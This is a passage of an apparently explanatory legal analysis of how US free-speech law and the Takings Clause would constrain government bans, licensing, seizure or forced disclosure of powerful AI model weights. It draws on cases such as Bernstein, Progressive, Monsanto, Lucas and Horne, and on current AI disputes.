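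Verification would also be difficult. Inspectors can look for large data centres and perhaps check how their owners use them, but they cannot confirm that a laboratory has no secret copy of a model. A promise not to publish dangerous weights would be easier to check because anyone can see a public release, but by then the agreement would already have failed to contain them.

A ban on publication would not cover every danger either. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine such models, and each would worry that others were gaining an advantage.

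Governments might therefore start with a more modest agreement. They could warn each other before a very capable open-weight release, share the results of hacking tests and give the operators of critical infrastructure time to repair weaknesses. AISI and CAISI set a small precedent when they assessed Kimi K3 before its weights became public. Sharing test results is risky, because a detailed account of what a model can attack may help the other government attack the same targets. Test scores and the names of affected products would reveal less than working attacks, and defenders could still use them to decide where to start.

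## Free-speech limits on stopping publication

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of users, it did not violate anyone's freedom of speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, and a private company can keep its own work to itself. But if Congress forbade Anthropic to publish the model's weights, the company could ask a court to strike down the law.

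No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### How a court would judge a ban

The company would first have to show that publishing weights is speech. If it is not, the government generally needs only a rational reason for the ban, and preventing cyberattacks would easily qualify.

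If weights are speech, a court would ask whether the rule targets their content. A ban on models that criticise the president clearly would, while a ban on models that can break into computer networks seems to target what the models do. But testers judge a model partly by the text it writes, so Mark and Scher think a court might treat even a safety test as a rule about content.

Rules about content face strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. Other rules that restrict speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important government interest. Such a rule need not be the least restrictive one possible, but it must leave people other ways to communicate.

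Mark and Scher think a careful AI rule could pass either test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States.

The court would also ask whether the rule is a prior restraint, a legal order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens. Courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards. This is a problem for controlling model weights, because punishing a company after it publishes them does not recall the copies.

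Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint: outright orders not to publish and licensing systems. They would expect an outright order if the government classified AI research. The usual test for such orders comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under that test, the government must prove that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Courts can uphold a licensing system that doesn't meet this test if it has enough procedural safeguards.

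### The encryption cases

The closest precedents concern export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the text programmers write in languages such as C. The State Department told Bernstein that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export either the paper or the code. It later dropped its claim over the paper.

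The Snuffle source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself because it lacked a hash function, a standard component that turns any input into an output of fixed length. The government controlled exports of encryption programs but not of hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

Bernstein sued in 1995 and won before the trial judge, Marilyn Patel. The government appealed, and a three-judge panel ruled for him 2–1. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection merely because it also has a function, noting that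 computers would soon respond to spoken commands too.

The licensing rules then failed because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court.

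Judge Nelson dissented because most people who want encryption software want to use it, and very few want to read it. This objection applies even more strongly to model weights, which nobody reads.

Fletcher's appeals court opinion expressly left open whether object code is protected, because Snuffle did not involve object code. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the court denied it protection, which would weaken the case for protecting model weights. Patel had gone further than Fletcher in 1996 and treated object code as a protected language too.

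In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before they could do so, and the case went back to Patel. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that the threat to him was no longer great enough to let him sue. She relied on a government lawyer's assurances that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). Courts still cite the 1999 opinion but do not have to follow it.

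Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case in Ohio. The government let him export his textbook without a licence but required one for his encryption programs. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code was not expressive enough to be protected. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

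The judges then sent the case back for a decision on the government's new rules, so they never ruled on whether the licence requirement was lawful. Their opinion was never withdrawn, though. In a comment in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger called the case the leading one holding that computer programs are protected speech.

Later courts have often accepted that code can be speech but still upheld restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios wanted to stop a website from posting DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the First Amendment applied to the program but upheld the order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher also mention an engineer whom prosecutors charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. He argued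 that code is speech, but the judge let the charges stand.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A US court has at least once stopped a publication because the information was too dangerous. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) temporarily blocked the article on March 9 and replaced that order with a preliminary injunction later that month. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports his reasoning that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

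Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that this was enough to meet the Pentagon Papers test.

While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

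The case gives the government some support for an order against publishing dangerous weights. A country with Morland's article would still have needed scientists, factories and nuclear material, whereas someone who downloads a hacking model needs only enough computing power to run it. But Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and he had clear proof of what hydrogen bombs can do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. AISI's 2026 tests are much better evidence of danger than anything available then, although they used a simulated network with no defenders.

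The *Press Connection* letter also shows that an order against one publisher does not stop another from publishing. If a second laboratory has an equally capable model, as in case D, it can publish its own weights while the first company is still in court.

### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms but probably not weights. Rozenshtein (2024) gives the fullest version of the argument against protecting weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot read the weights of a small model. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them.

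He thinks a model's weights are not speech just because someone might learn about the model by studying them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would cover almost everything.

Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court would apply a form of intermediate scrutiny. A restriction might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable. But most people use models through hosted access and do not need the weights.

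Paradis (2024) makes the strongest argument for protecting weights, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. A language model's training data consists largely of speech, and its developers decide what to include and how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". Paradis sees a model as a compilation of this kind. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

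He does not think it matters that people can't read a model's weights. The data in a digital photograph is also meaningless to people until a computer decodes it, and courts protect music even though a melody has no literal meaning. Limits on a model's size would therefore resemble limits on the resolution of photographs. He makes this argument only for language models and leaves out models trained on things like protein structures.

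The disagreement is largely about whether weights are instructions or data. Mark and Scher treat them as instructions, like object code. Paradis thinks the algorithms are the instructions and the weights are data that represent human speech. Because courts give instructions less protection, he would protect weights more strongly than algorithms, the reverse of what Mark and Scher expect.

Paradis has a good case against a law that targets a model's opinions. His argument is weaker against a law that covers only models able to take over a hardened network, because that ability has little to do with the developer's point of view. His argument also depends on how much of the trained model a court attributes to people. Copyright may not cover weights because a computer sets them automatically. Free-speech law has no identical rule about authorship, but judges could have similar doubts. *Is AI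 in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* notes that some justices in *NetChoice* questioned whether an AI system is an extension of its user's will, and suggests that the First Amendment is unlikely to do much to stop even burdensome AI rules.

A court could also take a middle position. Salib argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, and a model could be one of these tools.

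People who want to download a model may also have First Amendment rights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases protection for AI answers partly on Americans' right to receive information regardless of its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A Chinese laboratory probably has no First Amendment rights when it publishes a model in China, but an American could use *Lamont* to challenge a ban on downloading it.

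In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible, because a court that later decided weights are speech could strike down a system without those protections.

### Testing a refusal to license

The main precedent on safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher say a licensing system must have clear standards, decide promptly, allow access to a court, and put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government.

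Suppose Congress requires a licence to publish the weights of very large models, and the company in case C applies on March 1. The agency must refuse if the model can take over a hardened network without human help once testers have removed its refusals, and no model already available to download can do the same. The company can test its model against this standard before it applies. A law that instead let officials refuse whenever publication was "contrary to national security" would repeat the mistake in Bernstein's case. The secret federal framework of 2026 would also be a poor basis for refusals, because most companies have not seen its standards.

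The agency has 30 days to decide. It refuses permission to publish on March 28 and shares its test results with the company. The law should let a company publish if the agency misses the deadline, but the agency could ask a judge for more time to test.

On April 2 the agency asks a federal court to uphold the refusal, and the judge has 30 days to rule. The company cannot publish in the meantime, a short restraint that *Freedman* allows. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether a licensing agency must always be the one to sue. Requiring the agency to sue here would add little to its work and remove one possible objection.

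In court, the agency has to prove that the model meets the standard. The agency reports that the model took over the test network in nine of ten attempts. The company replies that a Chinese model that anyone can download for free succeeded in eight. If the judge believes the company, the agency's refusal should be overturned, because keeping one model private would add almost no protection. If the Chinese model never succeeded, the agency would have a much stronger case.

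If weights are speech, an agency would need a strong enough reason to block their publication, as well as good procedures. Maryland's film board differed because it was meant to stop films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones, and the procedures helped separate these from the rest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the agency would probably win, since the company could still sell hosted access and publish research about the model. Strict scrutiny would make the case much closer. Under the Pentagon Papers test, the agency could easily lose, because the damage would depend on what unknown criminals did later.

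A licensing system that applies regardless of content needs fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case on permits for events in public parks, the Supreme Court did not require all the *Freedman* procedures, but it still required adequate standards and effective review by a court.

### When a private owner asks for the order

A company that sues to stop someone from publishing its stolen weights is asking a judge to restrict that person's speech. The judge is part of the government, so the First Amendment applies to the order even though the company is private.

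*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* involved DeCSS, the same program as in *Corley*. The association licensed the system for scrambling DVDs to manufacturers, who had to keep it secret. DeCSS, which revealed how the system worked, appeared on the internet in October 1999. Andrew Bunner was among many people who posted the program on their websites. The association sued him under California trade secret law, and in January 2000 a judge ordered him to take it down.

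An appeals court reversed the order as a prior restraint, and in 2003 the California Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that the program was speech but held that the order was meant to protect the association's property rather than suppress an idea, and that the technical details of the scrambling system were not a matter of public debate. The court assumed that the association had a valid trade secret claim, so it told the appeals judges to check the evidence.

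In 2004 the appeals judges reversed the order again because the association's claim was too weak. DeCSS had spread so widely by the time the association asked for the order that the information was probably no longer secret. Without a secret to protect, the association had no good reason to restrict Bunner's speech.

If a thief posts a company's model weights online, the 2003 ruling supports an order against anyone who knows the weights are stolen, provided the company acts before many people have downloaded them. A researcher who posted part of a stolen model to prove that it was dangerous might have a better defence than Bunner had, because the safety of powerful AI models is a matter of public debate.

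In *Corley*, by contrast, the studios relied on a federal law against distributing tools that break copy protection. That law applied whether or not DeCSS was secret, so the court could uphold an order against posting it even though it had first appeared online two years earlier. A law against distributing dangerous weights could also stay enforceable after a leak, but it would have to survive First Amendment scrutiny.

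## When the government must pay the owner

A law that survives a free-speech challenge can still cost the government money. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clause does not stop the government from taking a leading AI model, but the compensation could be enormous.

Courts first ask whether the thing is property, and then whether the government took it or only regulated it. If the government only regulated it, courts ask whether the regulation destroyed all of the property's value. If some value remains, they weigh three factors from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal. The government may still owe nothing if it was stopping a dangerous activity.

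### Whether a model is property

The main case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use the data when it reviewed rivals' products and disclose much of it to the public. The court held that a trade secret recognised by state law is property under the Takings Clause. It noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, much like other property.

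Private model weights therefore probably count as property, but published weights do not, at least as a trade secret.

The constitutional right to payment is less certain for patents. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. In 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises" that the government can sometimes cancel. A separate federal law does let patent owners sue for reasonable compensation when the government uses their inventions.

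### Taking and regulating

The government almost always has to pay if it takes a thing for itself. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47% one year and 30% the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a penalty.

The court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, such as a car, just as it must when it takes a house. The growers were entitled to any profit left after the government had sold the raisins and covered its costs, but this did not excuse the government from paying for the raisins. In one of the two years, there was no profit.

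Courts are much more lenient when a rule only limits what owners may do with their property. The line between limiting property and taking it is less clear for information, because the government can use a secret without removing anything from the owner's computers. In *Monsanto* the court treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret. An owner who still has every file can therefore lose the property if the government lets others use the secret.

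### Total loss

In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina. Two years later, a new state law stopped him from building houses on them, and a state court found that the lots had become worthless. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that the government must pay if a regulation leaves land with no economically beneficial use, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use the owner wants to make of it. The state could not avoid paying just by calling the houses harmful.

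The *Lucas* opinion treats personal property differently from land. States have long regulated commerce closely, so the owner of goods should expect that a new rule might make them worthless. The court repeated this point in *Horne* but held that people do not expect the government to take their goods away. A law that made a model impossible to sell would therefore not automatically be a taking, even if the model lost all its value.

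It is unclear how the total-loss rule applies to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that required them to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists. A federal appeals court struck down the law, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Musser reports that one thought publication would destroy a secret's entire value. The other would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but thought the companies won under the three-factor test. The case is good evidence that forced disclosure can be a taking, but it provides no single rule for later cases.

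### The three factors

In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, partly because the owner could still run the station at a profit. Courts now consider:

- how much the rule reduces the property's value
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based an investment
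- the character of the government's action, for example whether it resembles a seizure or a general rule that applies to many people.

The court did not say how much weight each factor should get, so results are hard to predict. In *Monsanto* the company's expectations decided the case, and they depended on when it had handed over its data.

Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee secrecy, and the court held that a company in such a heavily regulated industry could not count on the agency to keep its data secret. From October 1972 until September 1978, the law expressly guaranteed protection for trade secrets, so using or revealing data from those years could be a taking. After September 1978, the law set out how the agency might use companies' data, and a company that submitted data anyway had no claim. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period, because a general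 criminal law already barred officials from revealing trade secrets.

Monsanto could not block the 1978 law even for the years when it had a good claim. The court held that a company cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking if it can sue the United States for payment afterwards.

### Dangerous trades

Some of the court decisions most favorable to the government involve businesses that endangered other people. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), brewers lost most of the value of their breweries when Kansas banned alcohol, and the Supreme Court held that the state owed them no compensation.

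In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the owner of a Los Angeles brickyard had bought the land, with its valuable clay, before it was part of the city. Houses then spread around it, and the city banned brickmaking in the area because of the smoke and fumes. The owner said his land was worth $800,000 for making bricks but only $60,000 for anything else. The court upheld the ban despite this claimed loss of 92.5%.

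*Hadacheck* is often cited to show that the government can destroy most of a property's value without paying. But the Supreme Court decided the case in 1915, seven years before it began to treat regulations as takings, so the Court did not apply any of the modern tests. The land also kept some value. The case is still useful to a government that wants to restrict a dangerous model, because a large loss does not by itself entitle the owner to payment.

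#### The reprocessing plant

The closest precedent for AI is probably a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services built it to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can also be used in bombs. The company got a construction permit in 1970 but needed a second licence to operate the plant.

In 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel indefinitely to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering Allied-General Nuclear Services' application. The company sued for $500 million, according to the U.S. Claims Court's opinion in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

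Allied-General lost in 1988 on two grounds, according to the Justice Department's *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988). The appeals court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. It also held that the company knew when it built the plant that it needed a licence and that the commission had to consider national security. Officials had encouraged the company to build but had never promised it a licence.

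The Justice Department wrote its account to persuade the Supreme Court not to hear the company's appeal, so it presents the ruling as straightforward. The first ground is weaker now, because *Lucas* later limited the government's ability to avoid payment by pointing to a harmful use. The second ground, which *Lucas* did not weaken in this way, would apply well to an AI company that trained a model under a law requiring a licence to release it.

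In the Federal Circuit case *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), a company had built an expensive fleet to carry used fuel to Barnwell. The fleet became useless when the plant did not open, and that company lost its case too. Businesses that depend on a restricted AI model could face the same result.

#### Bump stocks

A bump stock is a device that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the federal government classified bump stocks as machine guns and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in, without compensation.

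A federal appeals court rejected bump stock owners' claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). Congress had banned most private possession of machine guns in 1986 and let an agency interpret the ban. The court reasoned that the owners had never had a secure right to keep a device that the agency might validly classify as a machine gun. But in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removes much of the support for that reasoning.

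In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), another appeals court held that Maryland's own ban was not a taking, because the state neither kept the devices nor gave them to anyone else. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that the owners lost their property either way. The Maryland case is a better precedent for a ban on possessing model weights because it does not depend on an older ban.

In *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, Merrill (2025) offers a theory that would explain many of these results. The government already destroys rotten food and seizes illegal drugs without paying. Merrill argues that it should owe compensation only when it takes property to use as part of a public project. On this view, the government would have to pay for a model it took for military planning, but not for one it ordered a company to delete. Courts have not adopted the theory and instead rely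 on a long list of exceptions.

### Five orders against one model

Suppose a company has a private model with dangerous hacking abilities. It sells hosted access, and a buyer would pay $10 billion for the weights. The government could give the company any of these orders:

| Order | Strength of the company's claim | What compensation would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence before exporting the model | Weak | The fall in value from lost foreign sales |
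| Do not publish the weights | Very weak | The profit the company expected from publishing |
| Delete every copy | Uncertain | The market value of the weights just before the ban |
| Give the government a copy to use | Strong | A licence fee, or more if others get the copy |
| Reveal the training method to the public | Fairly strong, unless the law gave warning | The lost market value of the secret |

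#### An export licence requirement

If the company loses all its foreign customers, the weights might fall in value from $10 billion to $6 billion. That is a large loss, but a much smaller share of the property's value than the owner lost in *Hadacheck*. Export controls are also old and familiar, so a company with powerful technology should expect them. In 1871 the Supreme Court observed that an embargo can make property almost worthless without anyone supposing that the government has to pay.

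A short restriction is even harder to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days.

A company that thinks an order is illegal will usually do better to ask a court to cancel it than to seek compensation, because takings claims have traditionally applied to lawful government actions. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had found that the agency that imposed it probably had no power to do so.

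#### A ban on publication

In an earlier example, a company would have gained $100 million by publishing its model. A ban on publication would therefore cost it that amount, or 1% of the model's value. The company could still sell hosted access and stop others from taking the weights. The ban would also preserve the secrecy that the company's property right depends on.

A company whose business relied on open weights would lose more, but it would probably still lose its case if it could earn money from the model in another way.

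#### A ban on possession

A ban that made the company delete every copy would wipe out the full $10 billion. That total loss is the company's best argument against a regulation, but the Maryland ruling and the remark about personal property in *Lucas* favour the government. Strong evidence of danger would also help the government, particularly if nobody could use the model safely. The company could answer that hosted access had been safe and that destroying the model was unnecessary.

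The government's duty to pay could depend on whether the law lets registered companies keep their copies. If it does, as the rules on dangerous pathogens do, a company would lose only what it spent on registration and security, and its claim for compensation would be very weak.

#### Seizure of a copy

The order to hand over a copy resembles *Horne*, because the government acquires something for its own use. The fact that the company still has the original is a weak defense after *Monsanto*, in which the court protected the right to exclude others from a secret even though the owner kept its data.

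How much the government must pay is a harder question. Under *Horne*, compensation is the market value at the time of the taking. If the government keeps its copy secret and uses it only to defend its own networks, a court might award the fee a willing customer would have paid, say $200 million. If the government gives the copy to the company's competitors, the award could approach $10 billion.

#### Forced disclosure

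Requiring a company to show its training method to government testers in confidence would cause it little loss. The company's claim would be much stronger if the government then published the method, since the secret would be gone and rivals could use it. A court following *Monsanto* would measure the fall in the secret's market value, even though the company could still use the method itself.

Publishing the weights would destroy the secret too, but a government trying to contain the model has no reason to order publication. A safety law is more likely to require the company to disclose test results or a description of its precautions, which are usually worth much less to competitors than the weights.

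### Seizure and compelled use

The president needs authority from Congress to take over a company that refuses to cooperate. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without that authority.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make a company accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The government could use this power to demand hosted access to a model, or computing time on a cloud provider's chips. It normally pays the company's usual price, so the company would have little further compensation to claim for a taking. The original Act also let the president seize equipment and materials, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

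The government may not have to compensate other customers for their losses. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had bought a steel company's entire output during the First World War. Omnia had a valuable contract to buy some of that steel, but the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the contract and owed Omnia nothing. An AI company's customers would probably be owed nothing either if a defence order took priority over theirs.

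The government can also use the Act to demand information. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful uses.

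Anthropic said that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company remove these restrictions. The Pentagon is not known to have carried out this threat. It instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which probably took no property because a company has no right to future government contracts.

It is doubtful whether the Act would have allowed what the Pentagon reportedly wanted. Under the government's rules, a company can refuse an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude without the restrictions was a different product, and the Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model on different terms.

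The Takings Clause would not have helped Anthropic much. The company objected to what the military might do with Claude, but compensation covers only the property's market value. If the government has legal authority and is willing to pay, it can take the property despite the owner's objections on principle.

A government worried about a careless owner can buy or seize the model, which may help contain it. But the government may then use the model in ways the owner had refused to allow, and an extra copy gives thieves another target.

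The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control gradually, through reporting duties, defence contracts and restrictions on release, and to consider a full takeover only in a crisis. Takings law encourages this approach because the government usually has to pay when it seizes property but often does not when it regulates it. The Atomic Energy Act follows the same pattern. The government did not have to pay Allied-General when it declined to license the Barnwell plant, but the Justice Department acknowledged that the government would have had to pay if it had occupied or run the plant.

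### Senator Sanders's plan for a public share

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of major AI companies. He argues that the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth. A large public stake would also give the government influence over decisions such as whether to publish weights.

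The law professor Ilya Somin argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan would violate the Takings Clause, because stock is private property and taking half of it is still a taking. He points out that the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for cable television equipment.

Sanders calls his plan a one-time 50% tax, and the government does not have to compensate owners for taxes. Somin replies that the label cannot be decisive, because otherwise the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land. He accepts that the line between a tax and a taking is sometimes unclear. But Sanders wants control of the companies as well as money, and Somin thinks this clearly makes the plan a taking.

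This is a strong argument against the plan as Sanders described it. It would be weaker against a tax on AI profits that companies paid in cash. The government could also buy the shares, or press companies to sell them. Somin notes that the Trump administration used such pressure to acquire part of the chipmaker Intel. He considers that approach less obviously unconstitutional, but still open to legal challenge.

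He also warns that government ownership would make AI more dangerous by concentrating power in politicians' hands. He would rather restrict dangerous uses. Under compensation law, restrictions are also much cheaper for the government than buying half of the industry.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it is copyrighted. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI's first argument for an injunction relied on the Takings Clause, and it claimed that information about its datasets was a trade secret.

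A federal judge refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI was entitled to sue, partly because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But the judge found the takings claim too abstract. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own only in general terms.

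xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). On November 18, it asked the appeals court to reverse the decision, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not published a ruling by November 28.

xAI has a difficult case because the law asks only for a "high-level summary". LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law does not define how detailed this must be. A company could perhaps comply without revealing anything valuable. A future law that required a full list of datasets or a precise description of the training method would be much easier to challenge.

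California could also have made its law less likely to be struck down by creating a way to claim compensation. Musser points out that the Massachusetts tobacco law had none, and the court struck down the whole law. The pesticide law in *Monsanto*, which sent many payment disputes to arbitration first, survived. For AI laws, Musser recommends a similar procedure, clear notice about what officials may publish, and more use of performance standards that do not require companies to reveal secrets.

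### Whether stronger property rights make later control more expensive

If Congress gives AI companies stronger rights in their models, it might have to pay more to control the models later. *Monsanto* is the best evidence for this worry. In 1972 Congress promised secrecy for data that companies submitted, and in 1978 it withdrew the promise. The promise left the government open to claims for data submitted during those six years, but not for data submitted before or after.

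A stronger property right would also increase the compensation the government owes for some orders. Suppose a new law made stolen weights easier to recover, which raised a model's market price from $10 billion to $12 billion. If the government then took over the model, it would have to pay up to $2 billion more.

A ban on publication, by contrast, would not become much more expensive, because the company would keep its power to exclude others.

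Some stronger rights would even reduce what the government owes for disclosure. If the weights are protected only as a trade secret, a law requiring their disclosure might destroy all $10 billion of their value. If copyright covered the weights, the company could still stop rivals from selling the model after disclosure. The weights might then keep $6 billion of their value, and the government would owe at most $4 billion. Criminals could still download the model, so copyright would not help contain it.

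The worry is therefore justified mainly for seizures, possession bans and broken government promises. A new right would be most expensive if Congress promised that owners could keep and use their models regardless of later test results.

#### Rights with conditions

Congress could avoid much of this cost by attaching conditions to the right from the start. It might give companies that register their weights ten years of protection against copying. In return, the companies would need approval before publishing the weights, and would accept that officials could order them to delete a dangerous model without compensation.

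Both *Monsanto* and *Allied-General* support this approach. The pesticide company knew after 1978 how the government might use its data, and the nuclear company knew it might not get an operating licence, so neither could reasonably expect more than the law had offered.

The objection is that the government cannot make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit it has no right to withhold. Lawyers call such a demand an unconstitutional condition. Musser notes that scholars disagree about how far this objection limits the reply from *Monsanto*. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers had accepted the raisin programme by choosing to sell raisins. The court rejected this argument because selling an ordinary crop is not a special benefit from the government. It distinguished *Monsanto* because that case involved hazardous pesticides.

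The objection is fairly weak against a new property right, because Congress does not have to create one and a company can decline to register. It is stronger if a company needs the government's permission to sell any model. In that case, it is stronger for an ordinary chatbot, which is more like raisins, than for a model that can break into hardened networks, which is closer to a pesticide.

The condition should also fit the danger. In cases about building permits, the Supreme Court has required that the government's demand on the owner be connected to the harm the building would cause and roughly proportionate to it. A court might not apply exactly the same test to AI, but a company that wants to release a dangerous hacking model would have little basis for arguing that a duty to keep the weights private is unrelated to the risk. The government would find it much harder to defend a demand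 for half of the company's stock.

Conditions work best if Congress announces them before companies invest. A company that starts training a model after the law passes can account for them, but one that has already spent billions of dollars can argue that Congress changed the rules too late. It would still have to explain why it expected a dangerous technology to remain unregulated.
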